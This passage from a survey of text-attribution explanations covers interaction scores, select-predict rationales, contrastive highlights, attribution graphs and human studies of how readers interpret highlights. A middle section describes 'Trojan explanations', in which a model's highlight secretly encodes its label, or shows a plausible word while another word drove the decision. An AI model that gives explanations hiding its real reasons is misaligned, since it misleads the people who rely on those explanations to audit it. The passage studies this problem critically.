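Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 comparisons, and token pairs had the best in the other five. Span pairs had the best sufficiency in seven comparisons and the best simulatability in nine, where they improved the second model's F1 score by up to 7.9 points. The sufficiency result should be read with some caution because higher values are better under the formula, but lower values are better according to the captions of the detailed charts. Token pairs were more complex than single tokens and span pairs, which were about equal.

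Agreement with people is easiest to judge next to random highlights. These are the average precision scores for BERT on SNLI, in percent:

| Compared with | Highlight | Shapley | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words people marked | Single tokens | 75.5 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Words people marked | Token pairs | 74.9 | 79.6 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Words people marked | Span pairs | 75.6 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
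| Links people marked | Token pairs | 29.0 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| Links people marked | Span pairs | 30.2 | 57.4 | 39.4 | 33.8 |

For individual words, only the attention-based highlights beat random choice, and only slightly. The links are more informative. Attention-based span pairs scored 57.4, against 33.8 for random spans, but pairs based on Shapley values did worse than random. Pairs had a clearer advantage with BART on SNLI, where token pairs from integrated gradients scored 86.1 on individual words, compared with 70.4 for single tokens. On FEVER, many token pairs matched human links less often than random pairs did.

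Span pairs thus tended to agree better with people but had lower comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and attribute it to the extra words that make a span coherent. In "a guitar", the word "a" helps the reader but takes a place that could have gone to another influential token.

The deletion tests also don't measure the links between words. Suppose one highlight connects "guitar" with "instrument" and "man" with "man", while another connects "guitar" with "man" and "man" with "instrument". Both mark the same four words, so deleting them gives the same result. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their framework converts pairs into sets of tokens. Low comprehensiveness therefore suggests that span pairs include unnecessary words, but it doesn't show that the links are wrong.

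### The relation behind a link

A correct link still doesn't identify the relation between the two spans. "A man plays a guitar" entails "A man plays an instrument". Swapping the sentences makes the label neutral, because the instrument could be a piano. A highlight could connect "a guitar" with "an instrument" in both cases. The sign of an interaction score doesn't identify the relation either, since it only shows whether the spans together raise the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. A person could state the relation in words, and Sun's thesis uses span pairs as cues for written explanations.

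Neutral pairs also remain a problem. In "The man is a professional musician", the word "professional" has no partner in the premise, but a method that must connect every highlighted hypothesis word to a premise word will pair it with one anyway.

Even a complete list of interactions would describe only the model's outputs. Butler and colleagues' method answers the question "what combinations of inputs matter?", which they distinguish from the question of how the model computes with those inputs.

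Long lists are also hard to use. Kang and colleagues warn that reading interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues consider them harder to understand than single scores. Two hundred coefficients are too many for someone checking one decision. Showing only the top few would make the explanation readable but lose some of the accuracy gained by including groups.

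## What readers take a highlight to mean

A short, readable and accurate highlight can still give a reader a false idea of how the model works. The highlight shows which words mattered, but readers decide for themselves what it is for. A student who underlines a textbook may be picking out the main points or collecting evidence for an essay, and only the first purpose implies that the rest of the page is unimportant. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that highlights mislead when readers assume a purpose that the model's marks do not serve.

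### Causes and intentions

Jacovi and Goldberg take two terms from research on how people explain behaviour. Causal attribution describes the chain of events that led to an action. Social attribution adds an intention or belief, as when someone sees a woman drink a glass of water and concludes that she was thirsty. People also attribute intentions and beliefs to software. If a translation system keeps giving "doctor" masculine grammatical forms, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

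A highlight from a select-predict model counts as faithful because the predictor received only the words that the selector passed on. Faithfulness concerns only what caused the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation human-aligned if the model behaves as readers assume when they see it, and they use the term "aligned faithfulness" for explanations that are both faithful and human-aligned. Whether a highlight is human-aligned depends on the reader, the task and the use, so no single formula can test for it.

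Jacovi and Goldberg consider three uses of highlights. A person may want to dispute a decision, a developer may want to find the source of an error, and someone who doesn't know the right answer may want advice. All three uses rely on the assumption that the selector found the relevant text and the predictor then judged it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe several ways a faithful highlight can violate this assumption.

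### Labels encoded in the marks

Training usually rewards the selector and predictor for reaching the right label together. This reward doesn't require the predictor to use the meaning of the highlighted words. For example, a selector could mark words near the beginning of every positive review and near the end of every negative one. The predictor receives the marked words with blanks in place of the others, so it could infer the label from their positions.

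Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, because the highlight carries information in a form readers would not expect. The signal could also be the number of commas or capital letters in the marked text. Even missing evidence could be the signal, if the selector leaves out anything that favours the other labels and the predictor defaults to the one that remains.

One experiment tested whether real masks carry such signals in three select-predict models. A separate recurrent network received only the ones and zeros of each mask, without the text, and had to predict the model's decision. The three models were Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's from 2016, Bastings, Aziz and Titov's from 2019, and FRESH, a 2020 method that trains the selector and predictor separately. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent, with gaps where training failed.

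| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.22 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.11 | – | 54.23 |
| Evidence Inference (medical evidence) | 33.33 | 33.45 | – | 38.88 |
| 20 Newsgroups (20 topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.45 | 11.11 |
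| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.75 | – | 58.38 |

On IMDB, the masks from Lei and colleagues' model predicted its decisions with 69.11% accuracy, against 50% by chance. The same model's masks revealed almost nothing about its decisions on medical evidence. In a related test, Jacovi and Goldberg counted the punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the highlighted text. On IMDB, these counts predicted the model's decisions with 57.83% accuracy, compared with 51.22% for the same counts from the full text.

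The masks therefore contain information about the decision, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor uses it. A selector that works as intended could produce the same result. Suppose people who like a film tend to give their verdict in the last sentence, while people who dislike it complain throughout. Marks on the opinion words would then form different patterns for the two labels, even if the predictor relied only on the words. A more direct test would be to keep the marks in place, replace the marked words with neutral ones, and check whether the predictor still gave the same label.

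### "Iran" and "disappointed"

The selector can also make the decision itself and then pass on words that suggest a different reason. In a constructed example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The model wrongly labels the review negative. Suppose "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative label in the training data than "disappointed", and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the label positive. Suppose also that the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid citing a country as a reason to dislike a film. The selector can then choose "negative" because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor.

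The predictor relies on the selected words because of how the selector chooses them. Suppose only 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, since some viewers write "not disappointed". If the selector passes the word on only when it finds other signs of a negative review, perhaps 90% of the reviews in which the predictor receives "disappointed" are negative (both figures are invented). The predictor then learns to treat the word as strong evidence, although much of that strength comes from words it never receives.

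By the usual standard this highlight is faithful, since the predictor's only input was "disappointed". It is also plausible, which makes the problem worse, because a reader will assume that the model gave too much weight to one ambiguous word and will have no reason to suspect "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg reject agreement with human highlights as a remedy because readers want to understand the decision, while a method that optimises plausibility is designed to persuade them that it was right. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this failure only with imaginary models, so how often it occurs in trained ones is unknown.

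Select-predict models also tend to lose accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg compared the error rates of the three methods with those of similar models that read the full text. The increase ranged from nothing to 199%, and on one set of film reviews Lei and colleagues' method made 160% more errors, which would turn an error rate of 5% into 13%. The loss is not inevitable, since the select-predict model tested on FEVER outperformed its full-text counterpart. But having to produce a highlight can change the decision that the highlight is supposed to explain. Readers may not expect this of a model, because people can mark the reasons for a judgement without judging any worse.

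### Summary or evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that someone could attach to a highlight. Most of them treat the highlight either as a summary, which condenses the text before anyone has decided on an answer, or as evidence for an answer that already exists.

| Claim about the highlight | Summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The marked text supports the decision | | ✓ |
| 2. The marking came after the decision | | ✓ |
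| 3. The marked text is enough to reach the decision | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4. The choice of text did not depend on the decision | ✓ | |
| 5. The marking came before the decision | ✓ | |
| 6. The marked text contains everything that informed the decision | ✓ | |
| 7. The pattern of marks is enough for the predictor to reach the decision | | |
| 8. The marked text explains nothing | | |

The last two claims describe the failures above, and readers are unlikely to assume either.

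The choice between summary and evidence affects what a reader can conclude from unmarked words. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a long, mixed review of a book holder. One imaginary model highlights only "nice", while another highlights the main points for and against the product. Both label the review positive. Suppose a customer wants to show that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision. A highlight of only "nice" doesn't show this, because the selector probably used other text to choose which word to pass on. The claim seems safer with the longer highlight, which looks like a summary, but only if the selector summarised the review without first choosing a label.

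Select-predict models may not produce summaries, even though they select words before predicting. If the selector learns from the same labels as the predictor, it may make a hidden prediction first, so the order is really predict, select, predict. This possibility undermines the claims in the summary column. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a selector with no access to the final task could provide genuine summaries, but they knew of no model that worked this way. Summaries also suit tasks such as NLI poorly, because the answer depends on the relation between two sentences.

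### Predict, select, verify

Their alternative is to drop the claim to summarise and guarantee evidence instead. The procedure, called predict-select-verify, works as follows:

1. The predictor reads the full text x and gives a label, m(x).
2. The selector proposes a highlight h.
3. The predictor reads only the highlighted text, written h ⊙ x. The highlight passes if m(h ⊙ x) = m(x). Otherwise, the selector must propose another.

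For the film about Iran, the predictor would first label the whole review negative. The selector could then mark "disappointed" only if the predictor also labelled that word alone negative. This guarantees the first three claims in the table: the marked text supports the decision, was marked after it, and is enough to produce the same label. Accuracy cannot fall, because the predictor decides from the full text. The selector also can't secretly pass a label to the predictor, because the label already exists.

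The procedure does not rule out other influences on the decision. "Disappointed" might pass the test even if "Iran" tipped the full review towards a negative label. Readers can correctly treat the highlight as one piece of supporting evidence, but they repeat the earlier mistake if they treat it as the complete reason. The verification step resembles a sufficiency test that checks the label instead of the probability, and it does not test comprehensiveness.

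Verification also has the problem of default labels. If a model outputs "neutral" when given no text, almost any highlight could pass for a neutral pair, including an empty one. To help the model handle fragments, Jacovi and Goldberg used BERT, which was originally trained to fill in missing words, and trained it further on randomly highlighted texts. This should make its outputs on isolated words less erratic, but an uninformative highlight can still pass. They note that "nice" would remain a trivial reason for liking a book holder even after verification.

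### Why this label and not another?

Many highlights can pass the test for the same decision, so the selector needs a way to choose among them. Jacovi and Goldberg base the choice on the idea that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank something instead of nothing, but not why he chose water over tea. Philosophers call the actual outcome the fact and the alternative the foil, and an explanation that compares them is contrastive.

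Existing methods also have foils, but those foils are hard to picture. LIME implicitly compares a text with a mixture of versions that have random words missing, and many of those are not normal sentences. In a contrastive highlight, the foil is a label that the user chooses.

Suppose the model gives label c and the user expected ĉ. The user marks the words h that seem to support ĉ, and the model reads them alone. If it does not answer ĉ, the user learns that the model does not treat those words as evidence for ĉ. If it does, the method looks for the smallest addition that restores the original label:

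h_c = the shortest h + h_Δ such that h_Δ contains at least one token and m((h + h_Δ) ⊙ x) = c

The added words h_Δ are the answer to "why c rather than ĉ?". Without the user's highlight, the search can start from the longest selection that the model labels ĉ.

Jacovi and Goldberg tried this on AG News, a collection of short news items. One item reported that a software flaw in new Siemens phones might hurt the company's earnings. The correct label was business, but BERT chose science and technology. Without the headline, BERT labelled the item correctly. Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" (from "Cellphone") or "Users" from the headline restored the error.

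This tells a developer more than a list of important words would. BERT classified the body alone as "business", and the headline changed the label, so a customer disputing the new label couldn't fairly claim that BERT had misclassified the body. "Siemens" already appears in the body, so the company's name alone can't account for the mistake. Listing all three additions also shows that any one of them is enough to change the label, an OR relation that Shapley values failed to distinguish from AND.

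However, a different starting highlight h can produce a different h_Δ. The search is brute force, which is practical for short texts and small additions but not for long documents. Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrate the method on selected examples and do not test whether it helps readers.

### Contrastive scores for the next word

A language model that generates text has tens of thousands of possible outputs at each step, so the choice of foil matters even more. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, discuss the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". An ordinary highlight tends to give the highest score to "from", the word just before the answer. "From" explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why GPT-2 chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

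Yin and Neubig adapted three methods to compare the chosen word with a foil. For the deletion method, the new score is

S*ᵢ = [q(target | x) − q(target | x without i)] − [q(foil | x) − q(foil | x without i)]

where q is the model's output for a candidate word. In practice, they replace the token's embedding with zeros instead of deleting it. The table uses invented outputs to show how this works.

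| Erased word | Fall for "barking" | Fall for "crying" | Fall for "walking" | "Barking" rather than "crying" | "Barking" rather than "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| stop | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

"From" supports all three words equally, so it cancels out in both comparisons. "Dog" explains the preference for "barking" over "crying", and "stop" explains the preference for "barking" over "walking". Yin and Neubig report the same pattern for GPT-2. The contrastive score helps by narrowing the question to why the model prefers one word over another, but it is one ordinary deletion score minus another, so it still gives each token a single number and can't show how tokens work together.

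Yin and Neubig first checked whether the scores matched grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation should rank it highly. On such sentences, the average reciprocal rank of the deciding word rose from 0.728 with ordinary deletion to 0.951 with the contrastive version. When the choice was between "this mouse" and "this mice", switching to the contrastive version of a gradient method lowered the result from 0.984 to 0.507. The deciding word, "this", comes immediately before the answer, where the ordinary gradient method tends to put its highest score anyway. Contrastive scores generally had a bigger advantage when the deciding word was further from the answer. The test assumes that GPT-2 relies on the deciding word, so it doesn't measure faithfulness directly.

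The study then tested the highlights on ten graduate students in machine learning. Each student saw a text and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Some texts had no highlights, and the others had one of four types. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, giving 4,000 answers in total. GPT-2 was right in half the cases, so students could not succeed just by choosing the correct word.

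| Highlight | Accuracy (%) | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Students who found it useful (% of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | 74.50 | 48.25 | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.00 | 78.25 | 49.75 | 62.12 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62 | 79.00 | 52.25 | 63.88 |
| Deletion | 63.12 | 79.00 | 47.25 | 46.50 |
| Contrastive deletion | 64.62 | 77.00 | 52.25 | 64.88 |

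After allowing for differences between students and word pairs, Yin and Neubig estimated that contrastive highlights improved students' accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points over ordinary highlights (p = 0.050). When GPT-2 was wrong, students guessed little better than chance, whatever they were shown. The highlights also explained the same output students were guessing, so the study doesn't show that students learned anything from them that they could apply to a new text.

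### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a stricter test of whether explanations help people predict a model's behavior. They ran 39 tests with undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 answers. One small neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted income from a table of personal data. LIME was one of the five explanation methods they tested.

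There were two kinds of task:

- In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new examples. They studied the first 16 again with explanations and repeated the predictions.
- In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an input, its correct label and the model's prediction, then predicted the output for an edited version. They repeated the task after seeing an explanation of the original prediction.

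In both tasks, participants had to predict the model's output for inputs shown without explanations. Hase and Bansal also balanced the model's correct and incorrect predictions, so knowing the right answer was not enough to predict the model's output.

On tabular data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71% (p = 0.014). On text, it raised accuracy by 0.99 points from about 63% (p = 0.834). The 95% confidence interval for text runs from roughly −8.6 to 10.6 points, so a substantial benefit is possible, but the study provides no evidence of one. None of the other four methods clearly improved accuracy on text either.

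One failure shows why scores may not help. The model gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". In the edited version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the label changed to negative. LIME had given the three original words weights below 0.04 each, so removing all three should have changed its estimate by less than 0.12. But the edit also added new words, and LIME had no score for "devoid", which wasn't in the original. After seeing explanations from the various methods, participants got only seven of 13 answers right.

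Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did", on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME received the highest average rating on text, 4.78, despite its small effect. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants predicted more accurately when they rated an explanation higher. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points.

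Even success in a simulation test would not show what readers believe about the cause of a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such a test may not detect a selector that bases its decision on one word and passes a different word on. A reader who learns that highlights of "disappointed" go with negative labels could predict the model well and never suspect that "Iran" determined the label.

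### Misreading the scores

Some of the difficulty comes from how people read the colours. Schuff, Jacovi, Goldberg and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with every word shaded by its supposed importance to a model. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores behind the shading were random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the colour from the effect of the word.

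Colour had by far the strongest influence on the 7,500 ratings, so participants did broadly understand the display. But other factors shifted the ratings even when the score stayed the same:

- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, probably because a longer word fills a larger coloured box.
- Words in long sentences received lower ratings.
- A word's rating depended on how its colour ranked among the others in the sentence.
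- Ratings crept upwards during the session.
- Strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings.

The last effect suggests that participants mixed their own judgement with the model's. One gave a red full stop a rating of 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter, even though the display marked it as important. The participant expected the model to reason like a person, which is an example of social attribution.

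Not all of the effects recurred. A second study used German sentences, a fact-checking task and 25 participants. It confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and position in the session, and found that capitalised words received higher ratings. A third study used real scores from integrated gradients and confirmed the effects of word length and relative colour, but not sentiment. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) later reproduced the effects of word length, session position, capitalisation and grammatical role with SHAP scores on Wikipedia texts. Word length is therefore the best established of these distortions, and the evidence for sentiment is weaker.

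Better displays can remove some of readers' errors. Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bars of equal width above the words, and the effect of word length disappeared. They also adjusted the colours to cancel the expected errors, which removed the drift during the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither change fixed most of the other problems.

### Highlights in practical tasks

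In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave 95 people advice from GPT-4 models as they judged whether tutors had praised students correctly. The advice came with either a written explanation or highlights in the text. Written explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject good advice, but highlights had neither effect. Neither format significantly improved performance, and both slowed people down.

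Highlights can save time in other settings. *HoT* (2025) tested answers in which a language model marks the facts it has taken from the question. Participants took about 15 seconds less to judge whether an answer was right when it had these marks. They were also more likely to accept marked answers, including wrong ones. The model writes the marks as part of its response, so they don't measure what influenced it. A reader who takes them as proof that the model checked its facts is making the kind of social attribution that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about.

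People may strongly prefer written reasons to highlighted words when asked to compare the two. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 participants compared two explanations of why a system had classified product reviews as real or fake. One highlighted words using layer-wise relevance propagation, and the other listed reasons generated by a language model. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), the average rating was 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for mental effort.

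The writer of one fake review claimed to have bought the same toy for a daughter's Christmas present and a son's birthday. The written explanation stated the contradiction, but in the highlighted version readers had to find it among coloured words. One participant called the highlighting "quite difficult to follow". Naveed and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks like this one, where real and fake reviews share much of their vocabulary and single words give little indication of the label.

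These ratings measure preference, and participants never had to predict the system's behaviour. The written version came from a prompt for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", so its high trust scores are unsurprising. Most of the ratings were also so closely correlated that they may reflect one general impression. Given Hase and Bansal's results, it is unsafe to infer that participants understood the classifier better.

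Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, because human studies are slow and expensive. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model received an explanation of another model's answer and predicted how that other model would answer an altered question. Among explanations based on attribution scores, quoting the most important sentence helped most. Rewriting the top-ranked evidence as fluent prose helped only very slightly, although fluency seems to be part of what human participants like. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make such predictions without using the explanation, so its accuracy may reveal little about what a human reader would learn from a highlight.

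## Highlights compared with the model's internal computation

As the example of the sleeping guitarist showed, two models can react identically to the deletion of words and still work by different steps. Those two models would have given different answers to other texts, but some programs use different steps and still agree on every input. For example, one program could add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while another calculates n(n + 1)/2. For n = 100, the first performs 99 additions, and the second performs one addition, one multiplication and one division. Both return 5,050. They agree for every n, so nobody can tell from inputs and outputs alone which program is running.

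The same problem arises when a language model continues "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One hypothetical model has stored the answer "Austin" for the combination of "Dallas" and "capital", while another works out that Dallas is in Texas and then looks up the capital of Texas. If the two models give the same probabilities for every possible text, they also get the same deletion scores, Shapley values and interaction scores. A highlight would mark "Dallas" and "capital" for both models, but it could not mark "Texas" because that word isn't in the prompt.

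The difference matters when changing a model. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, a developer could update one stored fact in the second model, and it would then answer correctly for Dallas, El Paso and every other city in Texas. In the first model, the developer would have to update the answer for each city separately.

### Finding "Texas" inside a model

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for the intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It had three stages:

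1. They trained a substitute for the parts of the network that process each token position separately. The substitute imitates those parts with about 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature is a pattern of internal activity, and many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas.
2. For a single prompt, they drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and error terms for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. Its edges estimate how much one node directly affects another.
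3. They removed the weakest parts of the graph and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Together, these features activate others that favour the answer "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to combine the methods of the two constructed models, using the two-step computation and a shortcut in parallel.

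The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity inside the original model while it processed the prompt. When they suppressed one group of features, groups later in the graph weakened as expected. When they replaced the Texas features with California features recorded from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", and with Georgia features it answered "Atlanta".

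No deletion test could have shown this, because "Dallas" stayed in the prompt throughout the experiment. The swap is good evidence that the model's representation of Texas influences its answer. It is weaker evidence about how much the model normally relies on that representation, because researchers choose how strongly to activate the replacement features. Replacements that were not US states, such as China, had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

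Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples come from that quarter. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they can show what information moved between positions but not why the model attended where it did. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, understanding one graph takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

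### When the output becomes input

The Dallas prompt needs only a one-word answer. If the model instead writes "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin", the intermediate step, "Texas", becomes a token that a highlight for "Austin" can mark. Such written steps may not report the model's actual computation, but they do affect the rest of the text, because the model adds each token it generates to the input for the next one.

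This is a problem for highlights that cover only the prompt. "Dallas" may have little direct effect on "Austin" once the model has written "Texas", but without "Dallas" the model would probably not have written "Texas". In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) call the usual approach row attribution. It scores the prompt tokens for each generated token and adds up the scores, ignoring how generated tokens affect one another.

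Their alternative, called CAGE, uses a graph whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt and the response. They build it as follows:

1. For every generated token, they apply an ordinary method, such as deletion or integrated gradients, to all the tokens before it.
2. They set negative scores to zero.
3. They divide the remaining scores by their sum, so that the edges leading into each generated token add up to 1.

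The total influence of a prompt token is its direct influence plus its influence through every chain of intermediate tokens. The influence along a chain is the product of its edges. If A is the table of direct influences, the table of total influences is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A² covers the chains with one intermediate token, A³ those with two, and so on. The sum ends because edges only run forwards through the text.

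Here is an example with invented scores, in which the response consists of "Texas" and then "Austin":

| Generated token | From "Dallas" | From "capital" | From "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Austin | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Row attribution for "Austin" gives "Dallas" 0.1 and "capital" 0.3, so "capital" looks three times as important. CAGE adds the route through "Texas", which raises "Dallas" to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and "capital" to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, so "Dallas" now scores higher. The scores add up to 1. Each is the probability of ending at that prompt token if we start from "Austin" and repeatedly step back to an earlier token, choosing each token with probability equal to its edge weight.

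### How much the extra paths help

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five scoring methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. To reduce computation, they worked with whole sentences instead of tokens. One dataset consisted of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the original ones. They assumed that a good explanation of the final answer should give each original sentence a fair share of the credit. Their coverage measure counts the original sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share.

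Coverage improved in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by 134% at most. The gains depended heavily on the scoring method:

| Scoring method and model | Direct influence only | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence replacement, Qwen 3 4B | 0.191 | 0.442 |
| Sentence replacement, Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.437 |
| Integrated gradients, Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Integrated gradients, Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 |
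| Integrated gradients, Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 |

The 40% gain is in coverage, which measures agreement with an idea of how the problem should be solved, although the abstract presents it as a gain in faithfulness. If a model relied mostly on one sentence, an accurate explanation would score badly on coverage. Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, and CAGE's average gains in those tests were 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets. CAGE did better in all 80 of these comparisons, so the improvement looks consistent but modest.

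The graph can also suggest things that direct scores miss. In one example, a model had to list three facts from a set of five. CAGE's explanation of the second and third facts it listed also credited the first. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already listed to avoid repeating itself. This is plausible, but the graph shows only that the first fact influenced the later ones, not that the influence served this purpose.

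CAGE's arithmetic also relies on strong assumptions. It sets negative scores to zero, which removes any token that counted against the output. It also multiplies scores along a chain, which assumes that influence passes on in proportion. This can be false. For example, if the prompt asks for state names in capital letters, that request strongly affects the token "TEXAS". CAGE then gives the request some credit for the later choice of Austin, although the choice of city doesn't depend on how the state's name is typed. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, rather than a direct interpretation of the internal computation. The graph has no node for Texas if the model represents it internally without writing it.

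### Explaining a whole response at once

Another approach gives the whole response a single score and explains that score. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called MExGen. If the model's probabilities are available, the score is the average log probability of the original response. Otherwise, MExGen reruns the model on an altered input and measures how similar the new response is to the original. It first scores whole sentences, then divides the important ones into phrases or words, so it can handle long documents without testing every word.

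MExGen ranked influential text better than PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's standard method for text. The researchers removed up to 20% of the tokens, from most to least important, and measured the change in the response score. On summaries of news articles by a small model, the best version of MExGen scored 14.7 (higher is better) and PartitionSHAP scored 10.7. The gap was smaller on question answering, at 61.2 to 59.4.

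In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more people thought explanations were faithful when they were based on text similarity than when they were based on the model's own probabilities. The automated tests had not shown this advantage. Monteiro Paes and colleagues caution that the survey measures perception, not fidelity, and that their method "does not fully characterize how models make predictions".

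*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method for models that write out their reasoning. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the selected prompt tokens masked, keeping the response fixed. It then divides the change in the response's log probability among the masked tokens. Unlike CAGE's scores, the resulting scores can be negative, and they add up exactly to the measured change.

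To divide the change, DeltaTrace works backwards through the network and compares the two runs at every operation. Suppose an operation multiplies a by b, and a rises from 1 to 3 while b rises from 2 to 4. The product rises from 2 to 12. DeltaTrace multiplies each input's change by the other input's average, which assigns 2 × 3 = 6 to a and 2 × 2 = 4 to b. These add up to the full change of 10, but the part that required both inputs to change is split equally between them, as in a Shapley value. The final token scores therefore can't show how tokens interacted.

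DeltaTrace had the best score on one deletion measure for 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Six of the tasks hid labelled values in a long text. FlashTrace, a rival method, did better on the three that asked about several labels at once, while DeltaTrace did better on the three that asked for several values under one label. On a set of mathematics problems, DeltaTrace scored 0.232 and FlashTrace 0.349, where lower is better. In tests that hid relevant sentences among irrelevant text, DeltaTrace recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of them.

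Because Liang and colleagues keep the response fixed, a word's score depends on which part of the response is being explained. If someone masks "Dallas" but leaves "Texas" in the written reasoning, "Austin" may remain almost as likely as before. Scoring only the final answer would then make "Dallas" look unimportant. DeltaTrace can avoid this by scoring the reasoning and the answer together, so that the score for "Dallas" reflects its role in making "Texas" likely. Unlike CAGE, it does not show which part of the response passed the influence on.

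### Testing heat-maps on real failures

Most of these tests check whether a method ranks influential text correctly. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the more practical question of whether someone can see from a highlight why a model made a mistake on a standard benchmark. It also examines whether a graph of the model's internal states helps when the highlight doesn't explain the mistake.

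They collected failures from four benchmarks. Qwen3-4B produced the failures on GAIA2, and Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, produced the rest.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Share suitable for analysis | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with software tools | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
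| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

A failure was suitable if it could be traced to a single wrong token. Four language models each proposed the first token at which the response went wrong, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would have let the response continue correctly. They also required the wrong token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, to be more than 1 higher than the alternative's. This makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

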